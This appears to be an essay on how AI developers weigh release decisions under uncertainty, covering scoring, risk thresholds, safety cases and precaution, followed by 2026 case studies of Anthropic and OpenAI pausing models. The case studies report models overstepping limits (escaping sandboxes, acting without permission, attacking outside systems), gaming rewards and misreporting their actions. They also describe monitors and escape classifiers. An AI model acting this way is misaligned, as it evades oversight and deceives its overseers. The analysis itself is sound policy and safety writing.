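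A company can also present people's stories alongside the table. Gregory recommends narrative methods because people can describe feelings and moral concerns that they would struggle to score, and an analyst can use those descriptions to write a better scale. In the Claude study, some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, and the researchers summarise their reaction with phrases like "it wasn't me". Those words explain the harm much better than the finding that 0.018% of conversations showed signs of it.

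But a story doesn't show how common a harm is, and three moving letters can influence a decision more than the benefits to thousands of people the model helped. Stories may also fail to change the outcome. In March 2025, a month before the HH release, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but the company still released the update. A company could give such evidence more weight by requiring anyone who overrules it to explain why in writing.

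The last remedy is a screening limit, which suits wrongs better than a price does. However, a limit on outcomes still requires measuring them. A maximum dependence of level 2 would rule out B and C and leave E, but if the company can't tell level 2 from level 3 before launch, it can't tell which options pass.

Banning certain conduct does not always remove the need to choose a number, because filters make mistakes. Suppose a company decides that its image model must never make sexual images of real people without their consent, but its filter misses one such request in 100,000. The company must either withdraw the model or decide that this rate is low enough. It can keep the ban absolute only for things it does deliberately, such as selling a feature for making these images. A ban also doesn't help the company choose among the options that comply with it.

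### When there is no exchange rate

Risk managers in other industries sometimes accept more of one risk if they have reduced another by at least as much. They can do this only if they can compare the two. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI's economic, physical, societal and rights-based harms "may seem incommensurable" when combined. They also note that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

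Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his elderly mother. The student could have known exactly what each choice would lead to and still found neither better.

We can check whether someone who can't rank two options considers them equal by improving one of them. Suppose the network manager has thought hard about C and E and can't rank them. If she considered them equal, adding a million useful tasks to C would make C better. If she still can't choose after that improvement, she didn't consider them equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A minority of philosophers think instead that one of the options is better and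 the person doesn't know which.

The company's scoring formula can't represent the network manager's position, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Checking for dominated options doesn't identify hard choices either. If another option matched C except for one more useful task and a hundred more incidents, C wouldn't dominate it, but everyone would readily choose C.

Wang draws on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which a person may have several reasonable ways of ranking the options. Suppose the network manager keeps $w$ at 15 but thinks any $s$ from 30 to 45 is reasonable. C wins below 35 and E wins above it, so she can't call either option better. Adding a million tasks to C raises that threshold only to 36, still inside her range. She would have to add more than 10 million before C won under every weight she considers reasonable.

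This gives break-even values another use. If the break-even value falls outside the range of reasonable weights, every reasonable weight leads to the same choice. If it falls inside, better forecasts might still move it, but no single weight is correct. Wang suggests that AI agents could run several slightly different weightings and flag a choice as hard when the weightings favor different options, though he hasn't tested the idea. A company could do the same with a spreadsheet.

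As Wang and Chang agree, people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, even without new facts. Tossing a coin is fine for a minor choice, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a hospital must take on a new risk. A company might also call an awkward comparison incommensurable as an excuse to pick the more profitable option. It should therefore agree on the range of reasonable weights before anyone calculates which option each weight favours.

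Some people won't give a range at all, because they refuse to make the trade. They hold what the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls protected values. As Gregory summarises Baron's work, they may regard one violation as being as bad as a hundred. They also care about who is asked to make the trade, and they see refusing as a moral obligation. No finite weight can represent this view. If the network manager held it about dependence, even a very small chance of increasing dependence would outweigh any number of useful tasks.

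Philip Tetlock thinks people see some trade-offs, which he calls taboo, as a threat to the organisation of society. He predicts that politicians who face them will often avoid a clear recommendation, hide their own part in the decision, or delay it. Company directors have similar reasons to avoid these trade-offs. A director who would be ashamed to say that 35 million tasks are worth more than a level of dependence can make the same choice without saying so, by deleting the column for dependence from the comparison.

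People who refuse to consider trade-offs may change their minds. Gregory worked with people around Tillamook Bay in Oregon on options for cleaning up the estuary, and many at first refused to consider trade-offs. He and his colleagues identified who would gain and who would lose, suggested ways to compensate the losers, and gave people a workbook in which they could vote for options and explain their reasons. Most then agreed to take part. Several said they had objected to a process that left out their concerns, not to trade-offs themselves.

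This is one case, reported by someone who helped run it, and agreeing to take part doesn't prove that a person has no protected values. But the case does give the company a reason to ask the network manager what she is refusing. If she objects because the table has no column for something she cares about, the company can add one. If she thinks a company has no right to trade other people's ability to do their jobs for its own sales, the company should record her refusal and not invent a weight for her.

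## How can one decide when no probability can be trusted?

A company may know what it wants but have little idea how likely its safeguards are to fail. In the release example, the forecast of two incidents for option C depends on the filters working roughly as designed. If criminals found a trick that got past every filter, that forecast would be far too low, and there is no long record of similar models from which to estimate how often this happens.

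Suppose the company combines all its objectives into two scores for each option, one assuming that its safeguards hold and one assuming that they fail. The scores are invented and don't come from the earlier formula.

| Option | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. Open, strong filters | 80 | −40 | −40 | 64 |
| C. Vetted users first | 75 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
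| E. Vetted users only | 25 | 24 | 24 | 55 |

Under the maximin rule, the company picks the option with the highest worst score, which is E. E scores 4 points more than C if the safeguards fail, but 50 points less if they hold. Oddly, the company would have to choose E even if C scored a million when the safeguards held, because maximin considers only each option's worst score.

Under the minimax regret rule, the company chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how far its score falls below the best score available in the same situation. If the safeguards hold, the best score is 80, so B has a regret of 0, C of 5 and E of 55. If they fail, the best score is 24, so B has a regret of 24 − (−40) = 64, C of 4 and E of 0. C's maximum regret is 5, compared with 64 for B and 55 for E, so the company chooses C.

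However, an option's regret depends on which other options are in the table. Suppose someone adds a more powerful version of the model that scores 145 if the safeguards hold and −200 if they fail. Its largest regret is 224, so nobody would choose it. But it raises C's largest regret to 70 and B's only to 65, so the company would now choose B. This violates a standard consistency condition, described by Stewart (2025) in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. A company that uses regret should therefore apply its screening limits first, so that adding a reckless option cannot change the result.

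The third approach is to see how much the missing probability matters. If $p$ is the chance that the safeguards fail, the expected scores are

$$V(B) = 80 - 120p, \qquad V(C) = 75 - 55p, \qquad V(E) = 25 - p$$

C beats B when $65p > 5$, which means $p$ is above about 8%. It beats E when $54p < 50$, which means $p$ is below about 93%. Two directors who put the chance of failure at 10% and 60% can stop arguing, because both should choose C. A third director who puts it at 2% should choose B, and the company would still have to settle that disagreement.

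### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND, uses a computer model to test a plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail. Then they revise the plan, test it again, and ask whether the improvement is worth the trade-offs.

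In the release example, the forecast of four incidents for option B came from multiplying four guesses, such as the number of criminal groups and the share of attacks the filter misses. If each true value could be half the guess, equal to it or double it, there are $3^4 = 81$ possible futures. B exceeds the limit of five incidents in the 31 futures where more of the values are double the guess than half of it.

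The company then adds a rule to B. If it sees two or more serious incidents in the first three months, it restricts the model to vetted users for the rest of the year, when it expects incidents at option E's rate of one a year. A future that would have had 16 incidents now has 4 in the first quarter and 0.75 afterwards, which is just within the limit. The revised plan exceeds the limit in only five futures, those with at least three high numbers and no low one. However, the company loses half of B's 90 million useful tasks in each of the 31 futures where the rule takes effect.

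Failing in 31 of 81 futures doesn't mean a 38% chance of failure, because nobody has claimed that the futures are equally likely. Whoever chooses the ranges can also make a plan look better or worse. The description of what the bad futures have in common is more useful, because the company can use it to decide what to watch.

Lempert and colleagues report how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected. Nearly all of those 120 came from three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency could keep its early investments but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand,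 and act if the gap grew too large. That change alone reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30, and some extra recycling and storage reduced it to 25.

Customers who doubted climate change could support the revised plan without having to accept a forecast. That is probably the method's main attraction for AI, where people disagree so much about the future. But Lempert and colleagues are describing their own method's successes, and a plan that does well in simulations may still do badly in a future that nobody simulated.

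The method can also show that a conclusion depends on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain inputs and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about such payments. A developer's forecast of misuse could depend just as heavily on one assumption, such as that nobody will steal the model.

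Several people have recommended robust decision making for AI, but published cases of its use in a real AI decision are hard to find. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes it for governments deciding which emergency abilities to build. Governments would favour abilities that are useful in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones, and would review their choices when agreed warning signs appear. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for policies that hold up across several plausible futures, but does not use a model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, suggests generating thousands of scenarios.

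RAND has run crisis exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants played senior US security officials responding to a robot insurgency. In the RAND team's newsletter, Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. These exercises can show officials which decisions they are unprepared for, but they don't test one plan in thousands of simulations.

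Decisions about AI probably lack the model this method needs. The water agency could calculate how less rain would affect its supplies, but nobody can calculate as reliably how a new AI system would affect crime or the balance of power. Running a poor model 10,000 times doesn't improve it. The method is better suited to a narrow question, such as how many break-ins a release might cause, than to the future of AI as a whole.

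### Risk thresholds

Other industries often decide in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It cites a 1988 American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years. In British nuclear regulation, according to a 2020 document the paper cites, a plant's yearly risk of killing a given member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

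A limit like this applies to the harm itself, so a company can't satisfy it by avoiding some ability that turns out not to matter. It also puts different dangers on a common scale. If a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand deaths from cyberattacks but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same number from biological attacks, the inconsistency becomes obvious. As with any screening limit, the limit is harder to relax if the company sets it in advance.

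The main objection is that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough. There are few past incidents, experts don't fully understand how the systems fail, and governments and companies each hold information that the other lacks. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic ran from 0.15% to 13%. A limit of 1% would fall inside that range, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the risk was acceptable.

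A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require separate assessors for each step of an attack, who would find it harder to manipulate the total. Regulators also have to decide whether a limit covers each danger separately or all of them together. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If a company applied that combined limit to each of ten dangers separately, it could accept ten times the intended risk.

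Older industries haven't agreed on the right level of risk either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British authorities accepted a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people when companies transport dangerous substances. Swiss authorities accepted only 1 in 100 billion for tunnels and fixed installations. The activities differ, but it is hard to believe they differ enough to justify a factor of 100,000, so an AI company can't just copy a number from another industry and call it the accepted standard.

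Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead because they can test what a model does more reliably than they can predict what people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues want them to derive these thresholds from risk thresholds. The company in the release example could do this with its cyber forecast. Its forecast for option B had ten attacks getting past the filter. If the model's help is decisive in a share $s$ of them, the limit of five incidents becomes

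$$10s \le 5, \qquad \text{so } s \le 0.5$$

The company would then look for a test result that corresponds to the model's help being decisive half the time, and use that result as its capability threshold. If twice as many criminal groups signed up, the threshold should fall to the result that corresponds to the help being decisive a quarter of the time. A company that never revisits its threshold may therefore exceed its risk limit with a model that still passes every test.

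Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. That seems reasonable, though a company could then ignore an estimate it dislikes. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

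### Safety margins and reasonable effort

A company that doesn't trust its estimate can require the estimate to be well below the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires such a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for a model becoming more capable after its assessment, testers failing to bring out everything it can do, and people getting around its safeguards. They found that developers often fail to include a margin.

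In the release example, option B passes the limit of five incidents because its estimate is four. If the company thinks its estimates could easily be half the true number, it should leave a margin and accept only options with an estimate of 2.5 or less. B then fails, while C, with an estimate of two, and E, with an estimate of one, still pass. With a capability threshold, leaving a margin means adding the safeguards before the model reaches the threshold. A larger margin prevents more harm from mistaken estimates but blocks more releases that would have been safe, so choosing its size is partly a judgement about which error is worse.

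A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. Many industries therefore use two. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Below the lower one, the company doesn't have to do more. In between, it must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a principle from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The company has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

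ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is more demanding than cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a security measure costs \$12 million and would prevent half an incident on average, and each incident does \$10 million of damage (all invented figures). The measure costs 2.4 times the \$5 million it saves, so it fails a cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must still adopt it unless 2.4 times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. An engineer who sets the threshold at twice the benefit would reject the measure, while one who sets it at three times would require it.

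Critics therefore call ALARP vague, and Koessler and colleagues also report complaints that it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The vagueness is a bigger problem in AI than in an industry where inspectors and engineers have argued for decades about what is reasonable. A developer that decides for itself what is reasonable can always judge the next safeguard too expensive.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") could help with risks of human extinction. They note that if extinction is treated as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. ALARP would let a developer stop when further effort became grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm were infinite, no finite effort could be disproportionate, so somebody would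 still have to give extinction a finite value or set a limit on some other basis.

### Making the developer argue for safety

When evidence is scarce, it matters who has to produce it. If a developer may release a model unless tests show it to be dangerous, poor tests favour the developer. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car manufacturing to health care have since adopted them.

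Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument whose main claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Supporting claims address two dangers, that the system could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and that it could behave well in tests while secretly pursuing other aims. For each danger, the developer must show what it did during development, at release and afterwards, and point to the evidence for each step. A reader who doubts the main claim can see which part of the argument to dispute.

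One criticism of existing safety cases for AI is that they mostly begin when the model is finished. Engineers consider a plane safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An AI developer that finds no dangerous behaviour in a finished model has evidence closer to that from the test flight. On this view, the safety case should also cover earlier choices, such as which data went into training and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

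Even a complete safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both could be right, since an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe may not look hard for signs that it isn't. In the RobotCorp role-play, objections to a published safety case did lead the team to abandon its first plan, but the team had no product to sell.

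The more basic objection is that nobody can write an argument about a danger they haven't thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about failures that are unpredictable and severe. They also consider it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. Developers can keep adding hazards to a safety case after release, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, but they may discover a new hazard only after it has caused harm.

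Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because a company sets them only for abilities it already worries about. A safety case at least lists the dangers the company has considered, so an outsider can ask what is missing. But it doesn't help with dangers that nobody identifies. For those, the company needs general protection, such as releasing the model to fewer people or keeping the ability to withdraw it.

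### Precaution

People who favour the precautionary principle would make avoiding a possible catastrophe the main consideration, even if that means giving up large benefits. The principle is most convincing when the loss would be permanent and the benefit can wait. For example, a company that wrongly delays a programming assistant can release it next year, but humanity may not get another chance if it builds a system it can't control. The argument requires a credible reason to think that the catastrophe could happen, but not an exact probability.

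But caution can also be dangerous. If the company in the release example releases its model, criminals might use it to shut down hospitals. If it withholds the model, criminals might use another model to shut down hospitals through flaws that nobody has repaired. As Stewart notes, slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives. Someone who rejects every option that could end in disaster may have to reject both acting and waiting.

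A defender of precaution can answer that the two disasters may differ in likelihood, severity or permanence, and that precaution means avoiding the worse one. This is a good answer, but it requires comparing the disasters, which many people hoped precaution would make unnecessary.

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. One version permits either of two options if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. If two plans each have a 2% chance of catastrophe, it permits both, even if the catastrophe would probably kill a thousand people under the first plan and a million under the second. The first plan is clearly better.

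A weaker version requires people to reject an option only when it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to a comparable catastrophe, and the chances aren't negligible. It conflicts with the view that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify extra risk. For example, a patient might choose an operation that is more likely to kill her because it also gives her a better chance of walking again. If her choice is acceptable, even this version can't hold in every case.

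Defenders of precaution replied that Peterson had assumed too much. His proof required people to be able to rank all outcomes, but the defenders meant the principle for cases of deep uncertainty and incommensurable values. Stewart shows that the conflict remains even if people can't compare some probabilities or rank some outcomes. His proof needs only one acceptable trade like the patient's. The result follows almost immediately from how he states the two principles, but it does answer the defenders' objection. They could still insist that no benefit justifies extra risk of human extinction, which would limit the principle to a few extreme cases.

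Stewart also describes a way to combine precaution with trade-offs in two steps. The company first lists every probability it considers reasonable and keeps the options with the highest expected score under at least one of them. Then it chooses the option whose lowest expected score is highest. Suppose it thinks the safeguards have between a 5% and a 50% chance of failing. B is best below about 8% and C above that, so the company drops E. The lowest expected scores, at 50%, are 20 for B and 47.5 for C, so it chooses C.

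If the company considered every probability from 0 to 100% reasonable, all three options would pass the first step, and the second step would select E, as maximin does. But the company would then have to take seriously a chance of failure above about 93%, and people who say they know nothing about the probability usually know something about it.

Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and weighing expected benefits afterwards. That will appeal more to people who think no commercial benefit should count until the company has dealt with the danger. The drawback of either order is that a tiny difference in the first step can outweigh an enormous one in the second.

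### The value of being able to change course

A company can sometimes avoid choosing between caution and benefit by taking a step it can reverse. Suppose it starts with option E for three months and switches to B for the other nine if its safeguards have held. If the scores build up evenly over the year, this plan scores

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 25 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 80 = 66.25$$

when the safeguards hold. When they fail, the company stays with E and scores 24. The new plan therefore does as well as E in the bad case and much better in the good one, so nobody needs to consider E any longer. C still has a higher expected score if the chance of failure is below about 69%, but someone who wanted E for its safety can now have the same protection while giving up much less.

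The calculation assumes that three months with vetted users will reveal whether the safeguards work. That period might not reveal it, because hospital security teams don't attack a filter the way criminals do. The company would have to pay skilled people to attack the filter during those months, and even then the company might open the model to everyone just before somebody found a way to defeat the filter.

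A company must also be willing to reverse a step, even though by then it may have thousands of paying customers, some of whom can't easily work without the model. The water agency's plan included a trigger for corrective action. A developer could do the same by publishing before launch how many incidents would make it restrict access, and by giving someone outside the sales department the authority to do it.

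Some harms of waiting are permanent too. In Bostrom's model, some people die during a delay, and learning later that the delay was unnecessary would not help them. Briefly delaying a programming assistant rarely causes such harm, but delaying a model that could find new medicines might.

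## How were the hard decisions of 2026 made?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took several reversible steps, such as pausing a training run or limiting who could use a model. The questions for each of the four decisions below are what the company wanted, which options it considered, what ruled any of them out, who disagreed, and what the company published about how it weighed the options.

| Decision | What the company held back | What it allowed |
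|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Access for a consortium of chosen organisations |
| OpenAI, August and September: GPT-6 Astra | Some training for two weeks, its largest planned run for longer, and the strongest cyber functions at launch | Release of the rest of the model, in stages |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | The release it had planned for October | Further work on safety and alignment |
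| Anthropic, August: training environments | Higher-risk training for several weeks | Most of that training again by the end of the month |

Someone who knows only what was decided can rarely tell how the decision was made. In the release example, the company would choose option E, access for vetted users only, whether it allowed at most one expected serious incident a year, followed the maximin rule, or adopted the network manager's weights.

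### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than its earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company didn't make it generally available, but gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase joined, along with more than 40 other organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the consortium's purpose was to harden existing code against models like this one. Anthropic's longer-term aim, as quoted by the technology vendor WaveSpeedAI, was to let its users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

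Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) later reported that in April the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. If that summary is right, general release failed a screening limit, and its benefits to ordinary programmers could not have justified it. Anthropic would then have had to choose only how to give access to a few organisations.

Anthropic tightly restricted access to the preview but applied loose safeguards to those organisations. According to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documentation, classifiers monitored the partners' use of the model but did not block it. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. Organisations that already had the preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Under option C in the release example,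 the vetted users' advantage ends after three months because everyone then gets the same functions. Anthropic's partners kept functions that the public didn't have, so their advantage could last for as long as the public version's filters remained effective.

Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and tests, its first for a model it wasn't selling. The card provides a lot of evidence about consequences, but evidence about what a model can do doesn't establish why roughly fifty organisations should have it instead of ten or five hundred, or how much the wait mattered to everyone else. A small hospital with badly protected software, for example, would have to hope that one of the chosen organisations repaired the programs the hospital used.

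The sharpest public disagreement, in June, was about the government's authority over AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the US Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. In an essay that month, summarised by The Decoder, Amodei used Mythos Preview as evidence that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. He wanted something like aircraft inspection, with mandatory tests by qualified outsiders. The department and the company therefore disagreed more about whether the government should have to give reasons for blocking a model than about whether it should have the power to do so.

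### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to slow its work on Astra before it knew how dangerous the model was. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Acting before it was certain gave the company a kind of safety margin, because waiting for proof would have meant training a possibly critical model under the old controls.

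Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it aimed to keep its monitoring, alignment and security ahead of the risks. It moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, so capability research was probably interrupted longest.

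Under one of the company's new rules, monitors that find a likely violation of a critical security boundary page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The 20% overhead of the new monitoring applies only to the computing it covers.

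On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It had considered two routes to serious harm: criminals misusing the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

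OpenAI also restricted what most people could do with the model. A small group of testers got its advanced cybersecurity functions first, and other defenders were to follow. The company first released the rest of the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and would at first cause more friction than it eventually wanted. In terms of the release example, OpenAI accepted more refusals of honest users in return for fewer incidents.

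In the three posts, OpenAI doesn't say how many honest users it expected to obstruct or how likely serious harm remained. It mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. It also doesn't compare its plan with alternatives such as a longer delay or a release with no advanced cyber functions for anyone. Its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm repeats the wording of its policy. The posts leave out what its Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether anyone objected.

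OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both could be right, because a model might respect explicit restrictions more reliably and still do more damage where nobody has spelled out a restriction, especially if it is also better at attacking. If OpenAI and the institute ran each other's tests, they could find out whether this explains the difference.

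### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and gave its reasons mostly through its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. The company wanted the model to be persistent, respect authorization and report honestly. Astra was more persistent than its predecessor, but in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

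Jain explained the decision in two ways that fit different methods. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A large enough gain in persistence could have made up for a slight shortfall in staying within scope under a trade-off, but not under a bar. OpenAI may have made the trade-off when it set the bar, then used the bar to rule the model out, but this isn't clear from Jain's remarks.

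It is also unclear how far the model fell short. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. If OpenAI ran 40 evaluations and the model scored slightly worse on two, chance might explain the difference. If OpenAI ran three and the model scored much worse on two, shelving it was an easy decision.

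OpenAI had options between releasing the model to everyone in October and shelving it. It could have given the model to a few customers under close supervision, made it ask permission more often, or released it only for tasks that need no outside tools. Jain's published remarks do not make clear whether the company considered any of these or whether its product staff argued for one. The loss to customers was probably modest, because they had only just received GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement from one version to the next.

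A few days earlier, OpenAI had stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place, because a different model had got around its network restrictions during training. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule published in August covered this September alarm, the staff took far longer than the rule allows.

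### Anthropic's training environments

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It also paused the tests. The immediate aim was containment. During the pause, the company built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a training environment, and modified the classifier so that training would not reward models for evading it. Anthropic made the pauses public only after most of the work had resumed.

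The conditions for resuming are clearer than in the other three cases. By 31 August most of the training was running again with the new monitoring. Some high-risk environments had to wait for human review, and others for an improved classifier. Applying a screening limit to each environment separately is less wasteful than applying it to the whole training programme, because safe algebra exercises can continue while dangerous hacking exercises are held back.

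This was Anthropic's second pause of the year. In April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building new ones faster than they could check them. Many faulty environments let a model earn its reward by cheating. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and allowed them back into use only after they were repaired. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only when they met set security criteria.

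To test whether bad environments cause dangerous behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did nothing so severe, and neither did several of the company's public models. The experiment supports spending time on better environments, but it doesn't show how much, because ordinary training contains far fewer bad ones.

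Anthropic describes pacing within a company as decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Taken literally, that would give speed no weight whenever the two conflicted, and a company could always make training a little safer by waiting another week. Since Anthropic resumed, it must have decided that further waiting wasn't worth it, or that the remaining risk was acceptable. It doesn't explain in the post how it decided, how the pauses affected its schedule, or whether anyone at the company wanted them to be longer or shorter.

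Anthropic's understanding of the security incidents also changed. It had first described them as closer to operational failures, since somebody had left internet access open by mistake. In a later assessment, it concluded that its models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing the attack. Closing the connection fixes the operational failure, but if a model is also inclined to explain away signs that it is doing harm, the company needs to train it better as well. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to its staff and records.

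The delay in disclosure caused a different problem. In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At about the same time, some of its riskier training was apparently on hold. Anthropic may have meant only that its overall pace was safe. But investors, rivals and officials who compared Anthropic with OpenAI that month would have thought only OpenAI was pausing anything.

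### The dispute over pace

Each of the four decisions concerned one company's own systems. By the summer, people inside the companies were also arguing about the speed of the whole field. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

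The letter's signatories wanted a new ability to slow down together, which people could support while disagreeing about when to use it. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In a statement on the letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed the letter and went further, calling for clear, mandatory rules in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026).

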